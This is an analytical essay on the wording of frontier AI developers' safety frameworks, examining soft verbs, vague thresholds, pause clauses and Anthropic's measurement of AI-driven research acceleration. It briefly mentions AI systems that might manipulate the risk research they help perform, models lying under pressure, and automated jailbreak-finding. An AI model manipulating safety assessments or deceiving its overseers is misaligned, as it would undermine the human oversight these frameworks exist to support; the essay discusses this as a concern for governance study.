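# Discretion, Vague Language and Escape Clauses in AI Safety Frameworks

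## What safety frameworks are and what makes a commitment binding

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help a novice build a biological weapon, automate attacks on power grids, or speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

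METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): the three above plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe safeguards for the models they deploy, such as filters against misuse. Only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

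Much of this spread goes back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. Four more, including Nvidia, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Under the text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory commits to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it will stay below them. "In the extreme", signatories will not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The text states that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do so. Each company also chooses its own thresholds, and its approach "may evolve" as long as it explains the change publicly.

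METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (which now trades as Z.ai). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine developers, was still urging both companies to publish one.

Publishing a safety framework is no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for such frameworks, and some developers have responded by writing a second document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers therefore have to check which document contains a given commitment.

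In most cases the developer writes the framework, interprets it and can rewrite it. The more a framework limits what the developer can do while still claiming to have followed it, the more binding it is. The choices it leaves open are the developer's discretion. Whether a court could enforce the framework is a separate question.

### The if-then form

Most frameworks grew out of the idea that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and work stops until they are. The fullest explanation is in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. Part of its appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment. The doubters expect it to require little of them beyond some testing.

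In Karnofsky's example, the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model).

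Karnofsky wrote this example to be clear, without the commercial and legal pressures on a corporate document, and it still leaves a good deal open. A "substantial chance" means, "for instance", more than 10 percent. The malicious person has "perhaps" $50,000 and six months. The example gives no fixed figure for how much damage counts as catastrophic. Testing adds more uncertainty, because nobody can settle the matter by asking volunteers to build a weapon. Developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology, and can set the trigger early to leave a margin. Somebody then has to judge from the test scores how dangerous the model is.

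Early frameworks varied in how closely they followed the if-then form. Carnegie Endowment noted that in 2024 Google DeepMind defined its thresholds (the "if") but decided case by case which safeguards each one required (the "then"). Anthropic's version was stricter. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), now superseded, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

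Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. The promise to stop work has proved the hardest part of the conditional to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

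### The eight parts of a commitment

In an invented example, a company promises, "We will not release a model that scores above 50% on test T until an outside auditor confirms safeguard S." The actor is "we", the whole company. The verb is "will not". The trigger is a score above 50%, the required action is to withhold the model until safeguard S is in place, and the deadline is the moment of release. An outside auditor judges whether the safeguard is in place.

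The other two of the six parts are exceptions and the power to amend, and the sentence mentions neither. Since it lists no exceptions, the developer has no grounds for departing from it, but without a rule on amendment, the developer can rewrite it at any time.

Each row below loosens one part and leaves the others as they were.

| Part | Looser wording | What the developer may now do |
|---|---|---|
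| Who acts | "Our consumer division will not release…" | Release the model through its business division |
| Verb | "We aim not to release…" | Release it and explain that it had aimed not to |
| Trigger | "…a model that performs very strongly on test T…" | Decide that 70% is not very strong |
| Required action | "…confirms appropriate safeguards" | Show the auditor something cheaper than S |
| Deadline | "An outside auditor will confirm safeguard S in good time after release" | Sell access for months without S |
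| Who judges | "…until we are satisfied with safeguard S" | Approve its own work |
| Exceptions | "…unless a rival has released a similar model" | Release without S once it decides that a rival's model is similar |
| Who may amend | "Management may revise this policy at any time" | Change 50% to 80% the day before release |

With all eight combined, the promise becomes one that no release could breach, something like "Our consumer division aims to have appropriate safeguards, in its own judgement, in good time after releasing a very strong model, unless a rival has released a similar one, and management may revise this policy at any time."

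A single change is often enough to stop a commitment from binding, though. If the wording becomes "we aim not to release", the 50% threshold and the audit requirement still look strict, but they no longer determine whether the company can release the model. They keep some use, because anyone who learns that a model scored 60% and was released unaudited can ask the company why. The company may find the question awkward, but it will not have broken its commitment.

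Even the tightly worded original has loopholes. If a developer never runs test T, it has no model that "scores above 50%". If it runs the test with little effort, it may get 45% from a model capable of 65%. This happens without bad faith. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The developer could also pick a lenient auditor, or use the model internally for a year, since internal use is not release.

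Real frameworks mix tight parts with loose ones, sometimes in a single clause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has examples of all eight. In its main table, the column for the company's own plans mostly uses "we will", while the more ambitious column beside it uses "a frontier developer should". Because the actor and verb change, the harder demands are not part of Anthropic's own promises. For one class of weapons risk, the required action is to keep protections at least as strong as today's, although "specifics may change".

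The trigger for automated research includes models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, but the threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it has been. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of certain internal models within 30 days of its own determination that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A promise to delay development while Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

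In each of these clauses, the part that looks firm depends on the developer's judgement, so "who judges" is a good part to read first. In this policy, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

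### Precision, stringency and conduct

A commitment can be precise without being demanding. Precision is how clearly a text separates what complies from what does not, while stringency is how much protection it requires. Raising the invented threshold from 50% to 95% would leave the promise just as precise but allow far more models to be released without safeguard S.

xAI's framework shows how little a number can demand. METR singles it out, with Magic's, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks when most others do not. Yet xAI introduces them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. An outsider could perhaps establish that a model had crossed xAI's line. Nothing in particular would follow.

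A company's conduct is distinct from both the precision and the stringency of its policy, as a small episode at Anthropic shows. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests at three-month intervals. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, a delay that could be measured only because the commitment was precise. Anthropic said the delay had produced better tests, and in the new version of the policy it clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months. This made the text more precise but less stringent. Missing the deadline may even have been more careful than meeting it, though the only evidence for this is Anthropic's own account.

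A company can also act carefully when its policy is unclear. When Anthropic (2026) explained its February rewrite, it reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway. The decision was careful, but it does not show that the policy required those safeguards.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework allows the company to pause even when no clause requires it. If no clause required this pause, Anthropic could end it at any time without breaching a commitment.

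The central dispute about safety frameworks is how precise they should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve of them, concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do or to determine whether it has kept its promises. The Future of Life Institute accordingly wants measurable thresholds, since a promise does little to constrain a developer if nobody can tell when it has been broken. Anthropic disagrees, calling lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It has argued since 2024 that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or set off alarms too early. On this view, a precise promise can commit a developer to the wrong precaution. Legal theorists have long had a version of the same argument, about when to use rules, whose content is fixed before a case arises, and when to use standards, which leave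 the content to whoever applies them.

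## Verbs that promise and verbs that only permit

A soft verb can undo an otherwise strict promise, and the current frameworks mix firm verbs with soft ones, often within a page. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using it in September 2026 to rate its new model Astra in *Path to Astra*. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026. Google DeepMind's updated post (2025) dates version 3.1 of its framework to 17 April 2026. Anthropic's policy is still version 3.4.

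The table ranks the main verbs from firmest to loosest. "Critical" is the higher of OpenAI's two capability thresholds, for models that could create entirely new routes to severe harm.

| Verb | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| will | Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Letting seven months pass without a report |
| require | OpenAI: "Critical capabilities require safeguards even during the development" of a model | Rating a model Critical and training it further without safeguards |
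| expect to | Anthropic: "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" for guarding against known chemical and biological weapons | Never having expected to meet them |
| aim to | xAI: "aims to reduce the risk" that its models help someone cause serious harm | Making no attempt |
| may | xAI: "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Nothing |
| may consider | Anthropic, in its change log: "may consider pausing development or deployment" | Nothing, even if nobody considers it |

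A breach is much harder to establish when the verb is weaker than "require". An outsider who has the facts can show that a developer broke a commitment worded with "will" or "require". If the wording is "expect to" or "aim to", the outsider would have to know what the developer believed or how hard it tried.

"Expect to" is still more informative than "aim to", because it is a forecast. If attackers get past Anthropic's protections next year, people can see that the forecast was wrong and trust the next one less. A failed aim gives them less reason for distrust, since the company may have thought it was unlikely to succeed.

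In a statute, "may" can matter a great deal because it can give an official a new power. But a company already has the power to switch off its own servers. xAI, for example, could shut down its chatbot, Grok, without any framework.

Sentences in the present tense are harder to rank. Google DeepMind writes that it continues to apply mitigations before a model reaches its thresholds. The sentence would be false if the company were not doing so, but it contains no promise about next year. OpenAI switches tenses for what is evidently the same promise. On the first page of its framework, it writes that it "won't deploy" highly capable models without sufficient safeguards, and two pages later it writes "do not deploy". In a summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it writes that such models "must have safeguards". But it also writes there that it "may adjust our requirements" if a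 rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which could loosen the "must".

### How xAI turned "would" into "may"

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), published in February 2025, listed four responses to an imminent threat of serious harm. xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement. It would cut off the user accounts involved, shut the system down temporarily if running it made a catastrophe unjustifiably more likely, and carry out a post-mortem afterwards. In the finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, the same four steps appear in the same order, and each "would" has become "may". xAI also deleted "immediately" and added that it would contact law enforcement only "if we determine it is warranted".

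xAI removed a promise of outside testing in the same revision. In the draft, xAI wrote that it "will subject Grok" to attacks on its safeguards by internal and external red teams. The August text leaves this out and mentions external red teams only as people to whom xAI "may" show unredacted versions of its publications.

The draft was weaker than its verbs suggest. It covered only future models "not currently in development", and xAI introduced the four steps as ones it would "potentially" take. One could therefore see the August wording as more consistent. But in the draft xAI also promised, more generally, to take steps of some kind to stop the harmful event, and the August version changed that to "may" as well.

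xAI had also written that it planned to release an updated version within three months. It took six, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published soon afterwards, pointed out. The critique quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who paraphrased xAI's passage on deployment decisions as "we may do various things depending on the situation". That is slightly unfair, because the August text did set two numerical conditions for deployment. One was that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI left itself room to release a model anyway if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified.

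Later revisions restored little of this. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December 2025, kept "may" for all four steps. The June 2026 text keeps "may" for three of them. It uses "will" for contacting the authorities, but only about incidents that the law requires xAI to report.

xAI added other firm verbs in June. It will assess each frontier model's risks in full at least once a year, and it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model whose risks "are determined to be acceptable". In its footnotes xAI credits the EU's code of practice for its list of risks, and the new verbs probably have the same origin.

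"Will only proceed" is a strong verb, but the clause would be hard to break. xAI applies its own acceptance criteria, so it would break the clause only by going ahead with a model it had not cleared. xAI has not restored the promise of outside testing. It lists "human expert red-teaming" among the evidence it considers, but does not say whether the experts come from outside the company.

### Anthropic's plans, recommendations and goals

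Anthropic sorts its statements by how firmly it commits to them. It expects to achieve its own plans whatever other companies do. It also makes industry-wide recommendations, which it cannot adopt alone. Finally, it has a roadmap of dated projects, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

A developer's own plans can differ widely from its recommendations. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more dangerous. It thinks this would likely require a demanding security level defined by RAND, a think tank. Anthropic itself plans to extend today's protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on them.

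The line between plans and goals is less clear. Anthropic's plan for models that can automate AI research includes, under the words "We will", completing ambitious security research projects, monitoring all critical AI development inside the company, and building automated or internal red-teaming that outperforms the participants in its bug bounty programmes. All of these are also goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), and the company expects to have accomplished "most of" the roadmap's goals by the time such models arrive.

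A footnote in the policy partly settles which wording counts. It describes the column of plans as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, with nothing "separate or additional". On that reading, "We will" in the column is no firmer than the goal it summarises.

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to regular risk reports, to protecting staff who report violations, and to keeping its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* therefore goes too far in calling version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". But most of the firm promises concern reporting and procedure, and the statements about how safe future models will be are mostly expectations.

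### What open grading adds

Anthropic promises to grade its progress on the roadmap openly. Its archive, *Previous goals* (2026), gives the original wording, the target date and an account of what happened for each goal it has completed or changed.

The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of developing, by January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It finished in October. Its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

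Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security measures by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September, saying it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had not focused on physical security controls.

Anthropic's goal about keeping its AI model, Claude, in line with its published principles was due on 1 October. The company retired the goal on 19 October and conceded that it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data against the principles, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed.

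This is far more than readers usually learn about a missed goal. An outside critic had to point out that xAI had missed its three-month plan, whereas Anthropic published its own shortfall. Although Anthropic's goals are not firm commitments, its policy requires its risk reports to cover missed goals and changes to the roadmap.

Anthropic also states how confident it is of meeting many of its goals, so readers can check its forecasts. It was "highly confident" of finishing a report on data retention by 1 April, and finished on 29 March. For its tests of Claude's alignment, it had high confidence in everything except the work on interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings. Interpretability became an important part of the tests, and Anthropic fell short in an area where it had been more confident.

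Anthropic grades its own progress toward its goals. It decides whether "broadly achieved" is good enough, and can move a deadline before missing it. It says it "will strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them, which is only a promise to try. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. That review could confirm that Anthropic had reported on a goal, but it does not cover "substantive outcomes". A poor grade has no set consequence. When Anthropic retired the goal about Claude's principles, it kept only a plan to update the published principles within 90 days of using models trained on a new version, and put off deciding what should replace the rest.

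### How the frameworks word a pause

OpenAI has the firmest wording. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. The halt can therefore end once OpenAI has specified these measures, although a separate requirement to have safeguards during development would still apply. The instruction appears in a column headed "safeguard guidelines", which suggests advice rather than a requirement.

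In August 2026, when it had early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it wanted "to take the time necessary" to meet its standards, but did not mention the halt clause.

Anthropic's wording has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Now Anthropic "will delay" development only in certain scenarios that depend on its competitors. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". It would break this second commitment if it never discussed a pause, but a brief discussion might be enough to meet it.

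Anthropic made its freedom to pause explicit in version 3.1 (April 2026), after readers said that parts of version 3.0 were unclear. The permission is useful because, without it, a reader who saw the list of cases in which Anthropic will delay could conclude that it would carry on in all the others.

xAI's "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" concerns a system that is already running, so it is more of an emergency stop than a pause in development. Until June 2026 the clause applied when xAI determined that running the system would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of "a catastrophic event". It now applies to the likelihood of "a risk", which covers far more situations. After "will", that change would have been a substantial new burden. After "may", it costs xAI nothing.

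### When a hedge is accurate

Soft verbs can be justified, because a developer that cannot guarantee a result misleads its readers if it writes "will". For example, Anthropic's first policy used firm wording to call for a safety margin in its tests, so that a model could be scaled up sixfold before reaching a dangerous level. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

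Anthropic's current wording on chemical and biological weapons handles the problem better. The company says it "will maintain" the strength of its protections, which it can control, but only that it "expect[s]" them to keep working, because that depends on attackers who keep adapting. The policy would sound safer if it said "will" in both places, but the models would carry the same risk.

This defence covers results that a developer cannot control. It is much weaker for xAI's 2025 rewording, because xAI can decide whether to call the police, hire outside testers or switch off its own system. The draft required xAI to shut a system down only after determining that leaving it on was unjustifiable. That condition already addresses an objection xAI might raise, that an automatic shutdown could be the wrong response in an emergency, for instance if it cut off people who depended on the system.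 It is therefore hard to see what honest uncertainty "may" still expresses.

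## Undefined thresholds and unspecified safeguards

Even a commitment with a firm verb depends on its trigger. If a developer promises to add safeguards once a model can "significantly" help a terrorist, someone has to decide how much help is significant, because the frameworks rarely define the term.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological weapons. The wording below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025), which version 3.1 has since replaced.

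| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | How bad the weapon is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | The model can "significantly help" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The model replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists | As bad as COVID-19 or worse |
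| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Any known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | The model enables the expert, or does all the work itself | "Highly dangerous", if the threat is new |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | "Uplift" | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" |

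Suppose a developer runs a trial in which biology graduates plan how to produce a known pathogen. Those with ordinary internet access get 25% of the essential steps right, and those who also have the model get 50% (these figures are invented). One reader could call the difference significant because the model doubled performance, while another could disagree because a plan with half its essential steps wrong produces no weapon. Both readings are consistent with Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, and OpenAI's term "meaningful" would not settle the disagreement either. Google DeepMind's wording calls for an estimate of added harm, which the trial alone does not provide, because it would also require estimating how many people would try to build the weapon and how many would succeed.

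Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but its threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline. Fixing the year prevents a company from comparing each model only with the previous one, which might show a small improvement every time even if the improvements added up to a great deal.

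Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and the current version is the most specific of the five. Its footnotes give rough figures for the team's budget, the number of specialists and the scale of the catastrophe. A developer can evidently make a threshold much clearer without tying it to a benchmark score. Deciding whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a specialist is still difficult, because a direct test would compare the model with these specialists, and Anthropic estimates that only a few hundred exist.

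Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. In version 2.2 of its policy (2025), it listed the ability to automate sophisticated attacks as a possible serious risk but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in version 3.0 without settling the question (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but the policy does not require it to act on any result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission "odd, even now", but accepts that one can argue cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

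### Has AI progress doubled?

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing an adjective with a number. Its threshold for automated AI research covers both models that could replace its research staff and "dramatic acceleration", which roughly means that AI progress has become twice as fast because AI is doing the research.

The policy illustrates the doubling with an "effective scaleup", which multiplies growth in computing power by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If both grow threefold in a baseline year, it is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which compounds to 9 × 9 = 81. A threshold of 18 would be much too low, since an 18-fold year is only about 1.3 times the baseline pace (log 18 divided by log 9).

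An 81-fold year would not be enough on its own. Anthropic adds several conditions:

- Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- It must also be twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic has seen without such contributions, sustained over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
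- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The factor of two is exact, but "significant", "plausible", "substantial" and "likely" all help to decide whether it has been reached.

Anthropic arrived at this definition after trying others. In March 2025 it set a threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. By February 2026 it was finding this threshold hard to apply. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Some of its evidence came from a staff survey. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but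 partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, released in April.

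The two readings differ greatly because progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experimental computing power are equally important to finding better algorithms. On that assumption, doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). With the policy's illustrative figures, overall progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast.

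If computing power still grows threefold in a year of 81-fold overall growth, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. On the same assumption, researchers would need to be nine times as productive. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and she raises it to perhaps ten because discoveries become harder once researchers have made the easy ones.

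Anthropic therefore chose the interpretation under which the threshold is reached much later. It says it always meant this one and that the April update did not significantly change the policy's substance, although it lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold in its change log. Someone who took version 3.0 to be about productivity would have expected the safeguards much sooner.

The July revision, version 3.4, dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to a threefold scale-up a year without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since two years of threefold growth also give a ninefold scale-up, but it is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better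 AI systems at an ever faster rate. If slowdowns from other causes keep cancelling AI's contribution, the existing trend may just continue. Anthropic concedes in the same change log entry that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but it fits some of the safeguards poorly. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at this threshold because AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments, and might manipulate that research. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, yet in the July example the threshold would not apply even though AI is responsible for half of the progress.

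### A measurement close to the line

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With the policy's illustrative numbers, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2.

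METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project, looked at METR's later findings for October and thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

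Secrecy explains some of the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the released models could argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

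METR's main analysis, which used an index combining many benchmarks, found that scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. The choice of baseline could also matter, because a slow spell at Anthropic before late 2025 would make the later rise look larger than it was.

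The cause of the speed-up was also hard to establish. METR estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of it by October 2026, but the estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That is close to Cotra's estimate of what a doubling would require, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

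The words "observe or expect" in the definition make the threshold more useful and harder to check. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a developer that waited for a clear trend would act late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to assess than a measurement, especially when the developer keeps the forecast secret.

Even so, the number made the argument much more focused. If the policy had used only the phrase "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic could have called a near-doubling undramatic, and METR would have had little basis for objecting. With a threshold of two, METR could point out that "less than a factor of 2" was a misleading way to describe 1.97. Anthropic also suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. It would then matter less whether the true figure is above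 or below two.

### Simpler numbers

A benchmark score is much easier to check. Besides its limit of one in 20 restricted questions, xAI's superseded August 2025 framework required a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure.

Anyone with the test questions could check whether a model met these conditions, but they were lenient. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would have passed. A model could also have passed while answering just under one in 20 restricted questions, so a person who sent 200 could expect nearly ten answers, and might get more by rephrasing the questions it refused. Both figures measure how a model behaves, not how dangerous it would be if someone got past its safeguards. Anthropic's factor of two is difficult to measure but is closely tied to the risk it is meant to detect.

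### Translating thresholds into expected harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola and colleagues try to make different companies' thresholds comparable. They want a common minimum that outsiders could audit, so that no company gains an advantage by choosing a threshold that is weaker or harder to check.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they convert the wording into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. The risk from AI is the difference between the totals with and without it. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success cause $20 million of harm. If AI doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the harm rises to $80 million, so AI adds $60 million.

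An attack usually needs several steps to succeed in turn, so the risk model multiplies their probabilities. For an attack with five steps, raising each step's chance of success from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from 33% to 59%. Another factor adjusts for how the developer releases the AI model. It is 1 for a model open to the public through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

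The results differ greatly by subject. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum is feasible. But OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the harm that would follow, so a model could cross the first without yet crossing the second. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at the other two companies and cannot yet be harmonised.

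For biological weapons, the evidence was too thin to support any number, and the method was mainly useful for identifying what was missing. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues drop the harm model and propose to quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They find that such a threshold already covers the language of all three companies.

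The cyber calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, so a threshold based on reported losses would greatly understate the harm. The other inputs, including attack volumes, success rates and the effect of restricted access, are the researchers' illustrative values. Two auditors who chose different values could still disagree about a model, but they would know which number they disagreed about, unlike readers who interpret "significantly help" differently.

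Anthropic's threshold gives some reason for caution about the third result. Anterola and colleagues consider a threshold based on the rate of progress workable now, but METR had far more data than an ordinary auditor could expect and still could not clearly determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

### Lists of controls and strong arguments

Anthropic has become less precise about the safeguards that crossing a threshold triggers. Its early policies defined safety levels, each with a specific list of required controls. In October 2024 it made the requirements for the next level, ASL-3, "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", setting an overall standard instead of specifying technical measures.

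Anthropic published a detailed list of safeguards alongside that revision. It planned to let only approved software run on staff computers, require more than one person to authorise access to model weights, plant fake weights as bait for thieves and sweep its offices for listening devices. But Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding", so the most specific account of its safeguards was not part of its commitments.

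For future models, version 3 replaces required controls with a recommendation, at every threshold, to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It still lists some measures, but only as what such an argument "will likely require". Anthropic objects that lists written in advance are too rigid, explaining that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough.

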